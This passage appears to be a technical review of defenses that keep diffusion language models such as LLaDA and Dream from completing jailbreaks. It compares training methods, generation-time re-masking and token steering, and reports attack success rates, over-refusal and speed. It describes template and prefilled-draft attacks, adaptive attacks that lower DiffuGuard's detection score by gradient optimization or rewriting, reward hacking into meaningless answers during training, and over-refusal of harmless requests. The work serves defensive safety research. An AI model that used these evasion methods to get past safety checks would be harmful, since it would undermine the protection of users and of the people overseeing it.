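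LLaDA2.1 would suit a direct test of whether revision corrects harmful text, because setting its replacement threshold to 1 turns revision off without changing the model. Researchers could run the same harmful requests with revision on and off, and count how many drafts changed from compliance to refusal and how many changed the other way.

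## Training models to recover from an unsafe draft

DiffuGuard and the defense by Lee and colleagues correct a model's drafts without changing its weights. A developer can instead train the model to refuse even when its draft already contains compliant or harmful text. Those tokens stay in the answer, so the model learns to write safe text around them.

### Practice on contaminated drafts

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, argue that ordinary safety training fails because it always starts from a blank answer. It makes a harmful answer *r* to a request *q* less probable when every position is masked (draft r_0). But the same answer is more probable once a draft r_t already contains some of its compliant words:

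P(r | q, r_t) > P(r | q, r_0)

Lowering the right-hand side doesn't guarantee that the left-hand side falls too.

Recovery Alignment trains the model on unsafe drafts. To make each draft, the training system takes a request and a harmful answer to it, keeps a few random tokens of the answer and masks the rest. The model completes the draft, and a separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the diffusion model's weights to raise the expected score.

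The drafts get harder as training proceeds. With 128-token answers written in 128 steps, a draft taken from step *k* contains about *k* harmful tokens. At update *s* out of *S*, the system uses

k = ⌊k_min + (s/S) · (k_max − k_min)⌋

If the range were 0 to 32, the model would face 8 harmful tokens a quarter of the way through training and 16 at the midpoint. Training on the hardest drafts from the start didn't give adequate protection. Setting k_max too high led to reward hacking, in which the model wrote meaningless answers.

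The table gives ASR in percent for LLaDA on JailbreakBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The middle column is a control that uses the same method but always starts from a blank answer.

| Attack | Original | Trained from blank answers | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with 8 harmful tokens | 68.7 | 49.0 | 3.0 |
| Draft with 16 harmful tokens | 88.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| Draft with 32 harmful tokens | 96.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
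| PAD | 67.3 | 40.7 | 1.0 |
| DIJA | 92.0 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

Most of the protection against contaminated drafts and templates comes from training on contaminated drafts. This training adds only 3 points of protection against ReNeLLM, which could be chance. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the model can't recover if it doesn't detect that a disguised request is harmful.

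The remaining 35.7% ASR under DIJA depends heavily on the judge, since Llama Guard rated only 11.7% of the same model's answers as harmful. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 was enough to count as a successful attack, even though that score covers answers that aren't "glaringly inappropriate". Recovery Alignment helped less on MMaDA, where ASR under DIJA fell from 97.3% to 70.0%.

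LLaDA's average accuracy on eleven ordinary benchmarks barely changed, going from 52.2% to 52.6%. But its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, a loss of eight of the 164 problems, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 47.6% to 53.4%. None of the eleven benchmarks measures over-refusal, which is an important omission because Yamabe and Sakuma found that training on harmful examples alone caused over-refusal, and they added harmless examples to counter it.

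### An end marker wherever harm appears

A2D, by Jeung and colleagues, trains the model to end a harmful answer instead of writing a refusal. Training masks a random share of the harmful answer and sets the end-of-answer marker as the correct prediction for every masked position. For safe answers, the correct predictions are the original tokens. If 60 tokens of a 100-token harmful answer are masked, the model receives the other 40 as context and learns to predict 60 markers. The masked share varies from almost nothing to everything, so the model trains on nearly finished drafts as well as blank ones.

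Jeung and colleagues interpret the result as a harm classifier built into the model's predictions. If *h* is the model's implicit estimate that the prompt and draft are harmful, then approximately

P(marker | draft) = h

P(word | draft) = (1 − h) · P_gen(word | draft)

P_gen is the probability the model would give the word based on fluency alone. With *h* at 0.95, a word that would otherwise have a probability of 80% gets 4%.

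The test of A2D used 160 requests from HarmBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. In the "fixed opening" attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA with A2D | Dream | Dream with A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.5 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5 | 16.7 | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| Fixed opening | 69.6 | 1.9 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
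| DIJA | 82.9 | 1.3 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

Training LLaDA to write ordinary refusals to harmful requests from the same data source left ASR under DIJA at 79.6%. Like the control for Recovery Alignment, this suggests that a model needs harmful text in its drafts during training to resist it later. A2D also kept ASR close to zero on all three models tested when Jeung and colleagues supplied a harmful answer with only one sentence missing.

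A2D may do better than Recovery Alignment under DIJA because its task is easier. Yamabe and Sakuma consider it practically impossible to write a fully safe answer around many harmful tokens. A model that fills the gaps with end markers, as A2D trains it to do, doesn't have to make the surrounding text coherent.

The marker's probability can also serve as an early stop signal. At the first denoising step, the system checks the leftmost masked position and stops if the marker's probability there exceeds a threshold. It doesn't use later positions because even a harmless one-word reply has markers there. On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals of plainly harmful requests 6 times faster, with 1.6% over-refusal on XSTest. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made them 19.3 times faster, with somewhat more over-refusal. Some disguised requests pass the first check because the marker's probability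 rises only when harmful words start to appear, but the model can still stop at that point.

A2D has little effect on ordinary tasks. LLaDA's average fell from 41.4% to 40.6% in math and rose from 32.6% to 35.0% in coding. The largest loss in math was 2.1 points, on LLaDA-1.5. The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Jeung and colleagues report no refusals on XSTest without the early stop. They also tried 70 long prompts from OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The share answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1% on LLaDA and from 14.3% to 12.9% on Dream, but rose from 45.7% to 54.3% on LLaDA-1.5. The change on LLaDA was six prompts, so the test is too small to show whether A2D makes the model more cautious with long requests.

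### A refusal in the middle of the answer

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) train the model to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of its answer. They chose these middle tokens because attackers who can only send prompts have trouble controlling them. When they used GCG to force a chosen phrase into LLaDA's answer, the attack succeeded 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the 30th. They attribute the difference to LLaDA's tendency to fill in answers roughly from left to right.

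Their claim that the middle matters more for safety than the opening is less convincing. They planted different phrases in the two places, so the wording could explain the difference. In their own planting experiments, Wang and colleagues found the strongest effect at the start instead.

Their method, MOSA (middle-token safety alignment), compares a refusal sentence with a harmful one. For each sentence *S*, it tries every starting position *k* in the window and keeps the best total log-probability:

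score(S) = max_k Σ_j log P(S_j at position k + j − 1)

reward = score(refusal) − score(harmful sentence)

If the refusal has a probability of 0.1 at its best position and the harmful sentence has 0.001, their scores are −2.3 and −6.9, and the reward is the difference, 4.6. During training the reward leveled off at about 15 to 18, so the refusal had become millions of times more probable than the harmful sentence. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model. Each refusal also contains an end marker, which limits how much harmful text can follow a compliant opening.

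On AdvBench requests, MOSA cut LLaDA's ASR from 79.1% to 4.5% under TAP, an automated search for jailbreak prompts, and from 74.5% to 14.3% under Avatar, which hides the request in a metaphor. When the same training targeted the opening tokens instead, ASR was 29.6% under TAP and 23.5% under Avatar, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on targeting the middle tokens. Xie and colleagues credit the training questions, which include prompts written with 20 common jailbreak methods.

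Yamabe and Sakuma retested MOSA with different training data. ASR fell from 67.3% to 32.3% under PAD but only from 92.0% to 86.7% under DIJA. The weak result under DIJA makes sense because MOSA doesn't train on contaminated drafts, and a template attacker can write directly into the middle of the answer, which removes the advantage that Xie and colleagues rely on.

In Xie and colleagues' own tests, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3% on GSM8K and from 32.8% to 30.4% on HumanEval. They trained only on harmful questions, which caused over-refusal in Yamabe and Sakuma's work. These two benchmarks wouldn't detect over-refusal.

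### Training compared with repair during generation

The next table compares defenses against DIJA on LLaDA, all tested with JailbreakBench requests. The rates without a defense are fairly close, but the teams used different judges and answer lengths, so only large differences between defenses are informative.

| Defense | Acts through | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | Training | 87.5% | 1.3% |
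| Recovery Alignment | Training | 92.0% | 35.7% |
| MOSA, retested by Yamabe and Sakuma | Training | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| Steering and re-masking by Lee and colleagues | Generation | 85.5% | 63.4% |
| DiffuGuard, retested by Lee and colleagues | Generation | 85.5% | 76.5% |

In this test, training on contaminated drafts works much better than rewriting them. But it isn't clearly better than every defense that needs no retraining, since Hazimeh and colleagues' ReFuse reduced DIJA's attack success rate to 8.6% in a different test.

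The training takes little compute compared with building a model. Recovery Alignment took about 16 hours on four H100 GPUs because the model has to generate several answers for every update. MOSA took 12 minutes on two A100s. Jeung and colleagues give no total time for A2D, but they measured 9.7 trillion operations per training example. For the 3,021 examples and ten passes listed in their appendix, that comes to about 293,000 trillion operations.

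None of the trained models needs extra denoising steps to answer. Lee and colleagues' defense adds about 111 trillion operations to each answer under DIJA, so after roughly 2,600 attacked answers it would have used more extra computation than A2D's entire training. (The main text of the A2D paper gives 30,000 examples instead of 3,021, which would raise the break-even point to about 26,000 answers.)

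Trained protection also stays with the model when someone else runs it. A person who downloads LLaDA and uses an ordinary sampler gets no protection from DiffuGuard, but would get A2D's protection if the developer had built it into the published weights. All three teams trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the original model. If a developer releases the adapter as a separate file, the user can leave it out.

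Further training could also weaken the protection. In one control experiment, Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned the original models only on safe, helpful answers. ASR with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts rose from 14.6% to 44.0% on LLaDA and from 0.2% to 31.5% on Dream. They don't report the same experiment on a model that already has A2D, so it's unclear how much of its protection would remain after a user's own fine-tuning. Someone who controls the weights can also interfere between denoising steps, as the attack in *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) requires.

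Defenses outside the model are easier to update than defenses trained into it. An operator can retrain Lee and colleagues' 4,000-parameter classifier, or change its threshold, without changing the language model. Updating a trained defense requires retraining the model and rechecking its safety and ordinary performance. An operator can adjust A2D's early-stop threshold, but raising it doesn't remove refusals the model has learned. Xie and colleagues also doubt that adding training data for each new type of attack would produce a robust defense.

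### Using both together

A search found no tests of a re-masking defense on a recovery-trained model. The published results suggest that Recovery Alignment would combine well with DiffuGuard's repair. The repair leaves about 13 old tokens in a 128-token draft, and Recovery Alignment trains the model on almost exactly this situation. With 16 harmful tokens in the draft, Recovery Alignment lowered ASR from 88.7% to 8.3%. The combination would probably work less well against DIJA, because the attacker's template would still be in place.

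Combining A2D with DiffuGuard could undo A2D's protection. DiffuGuard's check ignores the draft, so it could flag a template attack that A2D had already stopped by filling the gaps with end markers. The repair would then re-mask most of those markers and ban them. Under Jeung and colleagues' approximation, banning the marker divides every other probability by 1 − h, which gives P_gen. The word A2D had pushed down to 4% would return to 80%. An implementation could avoid this by exempting end markers from the ban.

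## Measured protection, text quality and speed

DiffuGuard and the defense by Lee and colleagues are the two complete systems that check a draft and re-mask it if it looks unsafe. Both teams tested mainly on standard jailbreaks designed without knowledge of either defense. DiffuGuard did much better in its developers' tests than in most retests, partly because the teams counted different things.

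### What DiffuGuard's 14.7% includes

Li and colleagues report that DiffuGuard combined with Self-reminder, the short safety instruction in the system prompt, cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 47.9% to 14.7%. DiffuGuard alone cut it to 27.8%, and Self-reminder alone cut it to about 33%. Their abstract gives the 14.7% figure as DiffuGuard's result.

Each of these figures is an average of 24 results, from four models and six attack sets. The table gives separate averages, in percent, for the two template attacks and for the other four sets (WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench, AutoDAN and GCG). The perplexity filter is a simple defense that rejects prompts to which another language model assigns a low probability.

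| Defense | All six sets | PAD and DIJA | Other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 96.8 | 23.4 |
| Perplexity filter | 41.9 | 87.0 | 19.3 |
| Self-reminder | 33.1 | 76.6 | 11.3 |
| DiffuGuard | 27.8 | 46.6 | 18.4 |
| DiffuGuard and Self-reminder | 14.7 | 27.9 | 8.0 |

DiffuGuard's advantage over the reminder comes entirely from the template attacks. On the other four sets, the reminder, which is only a few sentences of instructions, works better than DiffuGuard, and DiffuGuard barely beats the perplexity filter.

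The reminder and DiffuGuard can reinforce each other. On LLaDA-1.5 under DIJA, the reminder alone lowered ASR from 97.9% to 97.3%, DiffuGuard alone lowered it to 51.5%, and the combination lowered it to 19.0%. The reminder probably has little influence while a complete harmful draft is in place, and more once the repair has re-masked most of it. On Dream, however, adding the reminder to DiffuGuard raised ASR under DIJA from 6.9% to 14.3%.

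Four of the 24 attack success rates were zero even without a defense. Three of these are for GCG, because Li and colleagues optimized its strings on the autoregressive Llama-3 and then reused them on diffusion models, where they mostly failed. The published average falls from 47.9% to 14.7% with the defense. Excluding the four zeros, it falls from 57.4% to 17.6%, which is the same relative reduction but means that more attacks get through.

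### A retest by a rival team

Lee and colleagues compared their method with DiffuGuard and Self-reminder under three attacks. The first was DIJA. The second put a long role-play text before the request. The third, PAP, used a language model to reword the request persuasively, in this case as if an expert had endorsed it. The table gives the average ASR (%) over the three attacks for JailbreakBench requests.

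| Model | No defense | Self-reminder | DiffuGuard | Steering and re-masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 41.4 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 22.7 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.8 |
| Dream | 18.5 | 15.8 | 42.2 | 17.3 |

The last column is Lee and colleagues' method. They found much the same pattern with requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

On LLaDA, more than half of their method's improvement comes from role-play prompts, where it cut ASR from 32.7% to 0.7%, compared with 14.1% for DiffuGuard. These prompts may have been easier for their classifier than other attacks because they trained it on WildJailbreak, which contains many role-play jailbreaks. PAP succeeded only 6.2% of the time without a defense, so the methods could differ little on it. DIJA remained a serious problem for both systems, succeeding 63.4% of the time against their method and 76.5% against DiffuGuard.

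The reminder's results are the most surprising. It lowered the average ASR on every model in Li and colleagues' tests, but in Lee and colleagues' tests, with almost the same wording, it nearly doubled the success of the role-play text on LLaDA, from 32.7% to 63.7%. Lee and colleagues did not test DiffuGuard and the reminder together, so it is unknown how the combination that produced the 14.7% would have done against this attack.

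Lee and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing DiffuGuard with their own method. They chose separate thresholds and layers for each model in their method but ran DiffuGuard in its "default configuration", and their paper's reference to a table of those settings is broken. Other teams also found that DiffuGuard gives LLaDA only weak protection against DIJA, so that part of the retest is believable, but the Dream result needs more scrutiny.

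### Broken answers on Dream

On Dream, DiffuGuard more than doubled the average ASR and damaged most of the answers. Lee and colleagues call an answer a "broken sentence" if it is blank, repeats tokens more than three times, or contains any token other than English words and numbers (separator lines are allowed). The table gives the percentage of broken answers on JailbreakBench requests.

| Model and defense | Role-play text | PAP | DIJA |
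|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| LLaDA, DiffuGuard | 5.3 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| LLaDA, steering and re-masking | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Dream, none | 0.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Dream, DiffuGuard | 89.0 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Dream, steering and re-masking | 0.7 | 5.7 | 1.3 |

On the other two sets of requests, between 68% and 97% of Dream's answers with DiffuGuard were broken.

The definition of "broken" is loose. The repetition rule presumably refers to tokens repeated in a row, because otherwise any answer that uses "the" four times would count, and nearly every undefended answer would be broken too. A single stray Chinese character would also make an otherwise clear answer "broken".

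Under DIJA, Llama Guard rated 60.0% of Dream's answers with DiffuGuard as unsafe. Since 90.5% were broken, at least 50.5% were both broken and unsafe according to these two measures. These could be readable harmful answers with a few bad tokens, or nonsense that Llama Guard flagged because of its vocabulary. Publishing a sample of the answers would have settled this.

The cause of the damage is uncertain. Randomness in the order of commitment would apply to math problems as well as jailbreaks, but Dream scored 33.9% on GSM8K both with and without DiffuGuard, so randomness probably isn't the main cause. The repair module is a more likely cause because it should run only when the full prompt differs from a bare request, and an experimenter has a separate bare request for each jailbreak but not for a math problem.

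This also fits *The Tokens Strike Back*, in which Yusuf and colleagues found that Dream's text became nearly unreadable when the repair could overwrite the attacker's words. The ban on old tokens might make the text even less readable. Dream inherited a multilingual vocabulary from Qwen, so if its preferred English word is banned, it could use a word from another language instead.

If Lee and colleagues ran DiffuGuard with their stated settings, the repair's speed is a less likely cause. With 32-token blocks, the repair would refill fewer than four tokens per step, compared with about 14 in Li and colleagues' tests. However, Li and colleagues list no block size for Dream, so imposing 32-token blocks may have disrupted the model in some other way.

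Dream performed badly in this setup even without a defense, scoring 33.9% on GSM8K, less than half the 77.5% that Li and colleagues measured. An implementation problem could therefore have affected Dream before DiffuGuard was applied. The retest is good evidence that DiffuGuard can fail badly on Dream under a plausible configuration, but weak evidence that it will fail under every configuration.

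### How the choice of judge changes the result

In an appendix, Li and colleagues compare their usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, with Llama Guard and human readers. The table gives ASR in percent before and after adding the defense.

| Model and attack | Llama Guard | Human readers | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, WildJailbreak | 7.8 → 2.5 | 22.5 → 6.0 | 24.0 → 8.5 |
| LLaDA, PAD | 86.5 → 17.1 | 91.5 → 21.5 | 93.7 → 24.4 |
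| Dream, WildJailbreak | 0.4 → 0.1 | 2.0 → 0.5 | 3.3 → 1.1 |
| Dream, PAD | 70.4 → 19.4 | 90.0 → 30.5 | 99.2 → 37.3 |

The defended results are labeled "DiffuGuard", but the GPT-4o-mini figures match the main results for DiffuGuard with Self-reminder, so the human check seems to cover only the combination.

Measured attack success rates vary by judge, but the relative reduction from the defense is fairly consistent, at 62% to 80% for every judge, model and attack in the table. The comparison with and without the defense is therefore somewhat informative even if the absolute rates are unreliable.

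Lee and colleagues report less reassuring results for Dream under DIJA. They judged answers with Llama Guard and with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss, they used StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, which cover whether the answer is a refusal and how convincing and specific it is on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Defense on Dream | Llama Guard | gpt-oss | Average |
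|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 7.3 | 35.8 |
| DiffuGuard | 60.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Steering and re-masking | 60.7 | 11.3 | 36.0 |

DiffuGuard helped slightly according to Llama Guard's ratings, but made Dream seven times as vulnerable according to gpt-oss's. The main comparison reports an average that hides this disagreement and rises only because of gpt-oss's ratings.

Lee and colleagues don't explain how they turn the three StrongREJECT answers into a success or a failure. If any response that isn't a refusal can count as a success, garbled text would raise the attack success rate. Garbled text can't explain all of DiffuGuard's poor results on Dream, because both judges recorded large increases in attack success under the role-play text and PAP.

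No fixed correction can convert one judge's scores into the other's, because which judge scores higher depends on the model. On undefended LLaDA under DIJA, gpt-oss gave the higher rate, 92.9% against Llama Guard's 78.0%. On Dream, Llama Guard gave the higher rate, possibly because it reacts to the harmful words in the attacker's template even when Dream fills the gaps with vague or harmless text.

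The choice of requests can affect the measured ASR as much as the choice of judge. Using PAD on Dream, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.2% on AdvBench requests judged by GPT-4o-mini, and 0% on HarmBench requests judged by the HarmBench classifier. The judges differed, but StrongREJECT's scorer, which runs from 0 to 1, also gave the two sets very different averages, 0.63 and 0.03. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf and colleagues also ran PAD on Dream with HarmBench requests and the HarmBench classifier, but measured 51.7%, apparently because of remaining differences such as the number of denoising steps and the exact templates.

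This problem also occurs outside diffusion models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight language models. Attacks written in languages with little training data had an average ASR of 96.0% when the judge only searched for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model applied StrongREJECT's instructions. A keyword judge can wrongly count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it would be a particularly poor choice for evaluating a defense that sometimes produces broken text.

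Nguyen and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request. Half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer under the stricter judge. Most tests of re-masking defenses report the share of single answers that are harmful, which understates the risk from a user who tries again. If each attempt had an independent 14.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, five attempts would produce at least one 55% of the time. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the actual figure could be much lower.

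### Accuracy on math and factual questions

Lee and colleagues also measured accuracy on ordinary tasks. The table gives their results in percent.

| Model and defense | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 82.5 | 34.7 | 55.6 |
| LLaDA, DiffuGuard | 12.7 | 6.0 | 55.5 |
| LLaDA, steering and re-masking | 73.0 | 34.5 | 55.3 |
| LLaDA-1.5, none | 82.5 | 35.6 | 56.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5, DiffuGuard | 15.1 | 5.3 | 55.8 |
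| LLaDA-1.5, steering and re-masking | 78.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Dream, none | 33.9 | 16.2 | 55.4 |
| Dream, DiffuGuard | 33.9 | 16.6 | 55.5 |
| Dream, steering and re-masking | 31.7 | 15.6 | 52.0 |

With DiffuGuard, LLaDA's math score fell from 82.5% to 12.7%, which contradicts Li and colleagues' own test, where it fell by only three points. Yet DiffuGuard left LLaDA's answers to jailbreaks mostly readable. The opposite happened on Dream, where DiffuGuard garbled the jailbreak answers but did not affect the math score.

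The most likely explanation for LLaDA's collapse is a change in block size. DiffuGuard's 12.7% is almost identical to the 12.9% that Nie and colleagues measured when they ran LLaDA without blocks, and DiffuGuard's published settings for LLaDA use a single block for the whole answer. If Lee and colleagues ran undefended LLaDA with 32-token blocks and DiffuGuard with its default single block, most of the collapse would come from the change in block size.

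The other scores are consistent with this explanation. They fell sharply on MATH-500, which needs long solutions, but hardly changed on TruthfulQA, which Lee and colleagues scored by exact match and which presumably required only short answers. The explanation is still an inference, because Li and colleagues list the single block for their safety tests and don't give separate settings for GSM8K, where LLaDA scored 74.7% without a defense.

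Lee and colleagues' method also lowers GSM8K scores, but by less. Scores fell 9.5 points on LLaDA, 4.0 on LLaDA-1.5 and 2.2 on Dream, while MATH-500 scores barely fell. Oddly, the drop was larger on the easier problems. The classifier may flag everyday word problems about people and money more often than abstract mathematics, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often it fired on either set.

### Refusing harmless requests

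In Lee and colleagues' tests, the defenses changed the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding requests as follows.

| Model | None | Self-reminder | DiffuGuard | Steering and re-masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 11.5% | 84.6% | 17.6% | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.0% | 83.3% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Dream | 32.9% | 51.9% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

Both re-masking systems only modestly increase how often the LLaDA models refuse these harmless requests. The reminder, by contrast, made LLaDA refuse about six in seven of them, along with 58.7% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which ask about common misconceptions and are mostly unrelated to danger.

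This makes DiffuGuard's headline result less impressive. The reminder accounts for the fall from 27.8% to 14.7%, but adding it to LLaDA might produce a chatbot that refuses many ordinary users' requests. Li and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on harmless requests, but they don't report a separate over-refusal rate for the combination. Shorter or milder wording might keep some of the protection with fewer refusals, but neither team tried it.

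Dream's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 23.7% with steering and re-masking. This looks like an improvement, but it is strange that steering toward refusal would reduce refusals. Re-masking most of the prompt may have led Dream to answer a different question, which the judge would still count as compliance. Checking whether the new answers were useful would show whether users benefited.

In their retest, Yusuf and colleagues found higher absolute refusal rates for Dream, using WildGuard, another safety classifier, to judge its responses to 250 harmless XSTest requests. Undefended Dream refused 55.5% of the requests. With DiffuGuard, it refused 54.6% when the repair could change only generated text and 64.1% when it could also change fixed text.

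Yusuf and colleagues' own method, SADDER, checks each masked position and shifts risky predictions away from unsafe text. One version cut refusals on XSTest to 17.9% and lowered ASR under PAD from 51.7% to 42.7%, but had little effect on ASR under DIJA. On the harmful counterparts of the XSTest requests, the share of answers that WildGuard rated harmful rose from 0% to 6.9%, so the model should have kept some of the refusals it lost.

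### Speed

Li and colleagues measured generation speed with and without DiffuGuard and call the added delay "negligible". The number of passes through the network also suggests a small delay for ordinary prompts, since the check needs only one extra pass over the bare request, which adds 1.6% to a 64-step run. A repair adds eight more passes, bringing the total increase to about 14%.

In retests, the amount of extra computation depended on the attack. In Yusuf and colleagues' test on Dream, the version of DiffuGuard that could overwrite fixed text used 9 extra passes per answer under PAD, an increase of 8%, and 45 under DIJA, an increase of 49%. These extra passes would run mainly on flagged prompts, so the average delay would depend on how many users attack the service or trigger the check by accident.

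With a single check, Lee and colleagues' method added about 20% to the computation under DIJA. Their earlier version, which re-masked individual tokens over several rounds, increased the number of passes by 21% to 26% in Yusuf and colleagues' tests on Dream. It also raised perplexity under DIJA from 11 to 46.

An operator with more computing power could instead generate several complete answers and keep the best. Yusuf and colleagues tried this with LLaDA's base model on 600 openings likely to lead to toxic text. Llama Guard rated 38.6% of the ordinary continuations unsafe. The table compares two ways of lowering that figure.

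| Method | Unsafe | Perplexity | Passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 38.6% | 21 | 32 |
| Earlier version of steering and re-masking | 22.4% | 225 | 62 |
| Best of eight answers | 19.0% | 21 | 256 |

Choosing among eight answers was slightly safer than re-masking and kept the text fluent, but it took four times as many passes, plus the computation needed to score the answers. Re-masking saves computation by reusing part of a draft, but here it produced text to which another language model assigned very low probability. The tests used 32-token continuations from a model with no safety training, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks of a chatbot. Choosing among answers also fails when all of them are bad. On UDLM, a diffusion model that starts from random tokens instead of masks, generating up to eight answers gave no improvement.

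### Changing predictions without re-masking

The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), which Yusuf and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tries to keep harmful tokens from being committed in the first place. At each early step, it compares the draft with about 1,000 unsafe reference texts and works out which words those texts would put in the masked positions. It then lowers the probability of those words:

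P_new(word) ∝ P(word) · (P(word) / P_unsafe(word))^β

β grows with the draft's similarity to the references. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 40%, while the probabilities from the references are 90% and 10%. With β = 1, "Sure" falls to 20% and "Sorry" rises to 80%. In the jailbreak tests, SAD made this adjustment only during about the first 18 of 64 steps. The table gives ASR in percent on WildJailbreak requests, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

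| Model and attack | None | SAD | DiffuGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 45.6 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 30.2 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 59.5 | 57.4 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Dream, PAD | 15.4 | 14.8 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Dream, DIJA | 61.7 | 54.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

SAD clearly beats DiffuGuard on LLaDA under PAD, but DiffuGuard beats SAD under DIJA. Combining them gives little more protection than the better of the two alone, except perhaps on Dream under DIJA. The comparison somewhat favors SAD because Yusuf and colleagues report the configuration with the lowest ASR in each case.

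A perplexity filter protected LLaDA against DIJA far better than either method, cutting ASR from 59.5% to 12.2%. In Li and colleagues' test, a similar filter lowered ASR only from 98.7% to 90.2%. Different thresholds probably explain much of the difference. A strict threshold might also reject harmless templates, which Yusuf and colleagues' jailbreak test doesn't measure.

When LLaDA received WildJailbreak requests without a template, SAD also cut the share of answers containing a refusal phrase from 87.4% to 6.6%, but ASR barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. The reference texts were a Llama model's responses to harmful requests. If some of those responses were refusals, SAD would have pushed LLaDA away from phrases like "I'm sorry". The low ASR suggests that the new answers were mostly harmless, but they may not have been useful or clear.

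SAD's speed depends mostly on how many steps it changes. In a 256-step run on LLaDA, applying SAD to 64 steps reduced answers per second by 18%, and applying it to 192 steps reduced them by 37%. Increasing the reference set from 100 texts to 5,000 changed the speed by at most 2.3%. The safety proof applies only to an ideal version of SAD that nobody can compute. Yusuf and colleagues describe SAD as steering toward "provably safe regions", but they also say the practical method is "not a safety certificate".

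### Longer answers and larger models

Nearly all the jailbreak results here come from answers of 128 tokens, or about 100 English words. Chatbots often write ten times as much. DiffuGuard and the method from Lee and colleagues each inspect a draft only once, around the end of the first block. With 32-token blocks, the first block is a quarter of a 128-token answer but only 3% of a 1,024-token one. A model could open with harmless background and reach the dangerous part long after the check.

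A single large block would avoid that problem but make DiffuGuard's repair harder. Reopening 90% of a 1,024-token block leaves about 922 positions to fill. In the published eight extra steps, the model would have to commit about 115 tokens per pass, and its predictions would conflict much more often than at 14 per pass. More repair steps would reduce the conflicts, but the delay would no longer be small.

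The tested models have seven or eight billion parameters, while newer diffusion models have 25 billion or 100 billion. A larger model might recognize disguised requests more reliably, and its text might survive re-masking better, but it could also give an attacker more useful help when the defense fails. The existing settings won't transfer automatically. Lee and colleagues needed a detection threshold about twice as high for LLaDA-1.5 as for LLaDA, which has the same size and design and differs only in its final training.

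## Attackers who know about the defense

An adaptive attacker knows how a defense works and designs the attack to get past it. A search found adaptive tests of only one re-masking defense, DiffuGuard, and its developers ran them. Against the strongest attack tested, DiffuGuard lost half of its protection on LLaDA and more than three-quarters on Dream.

### Three adaptive versions of PAD

In an appendix, Li and colleagues modified PAD in three ways. First, they sampled five answers to each prompt, at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.1, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. Second, they used gradient optimization to adjust the prompt to lower its Safety Divergence, the distance that DiffuGuard's check compares with a threshold. Third, they had another language model, o3-mini, rewrite prompts to lower the same distance.

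The results labeled "DiffuGuard" match those for DiffuGuard plus Self-reminder, as in the paper's comparison of judges, so Self-reminder was probably on in all of these tests. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Model and attack | No defense | DiffuGuard and reminder | Protection in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, ordinary PAD | 93.7 | 24.4 | 69 |
| LLaDA, five samples | 98.9 | 36.0 | 63 |
| LLaDA, gradient optimization | 88.3 | 44.4 | 44 |
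| LLaDA, rewriting | 98.8 | 65.6 | 33 |
| Dream, ordinary PAD | 99.2 | 37.3 | 62 |
| Dream, five samples | 100.0 | 40.4 | 60 |
| Dream, gradient optimization | 96.0 | 66.0 | 30 |
| Dream, rewriting | 98.3 | 84.6 | 14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that DiffuGuard "maintains robust defensive capabilities". That is fair for the five-sample test, where most of the protection survived, but not for the rewriting test, where about two-thirds of attacks on LLaDA and five-sixths of attacks on Dream succeeded. The defense still helped in the rewriting test, but not enough for an operator to rely on it.

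These results are also lower limits on how well an attack can do. Li and colleagues call their own attacks "straightforward", and an attacker with more time or a better method could do at least as well.

Gradient optimization hid the attack from the check but also made it slightly weaker, lowering ASR on the undefended models by 5 points on LLaDA and 3 on Dream. Rewriting barely lowered ASR on these models.

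### Which part of the defense gave way

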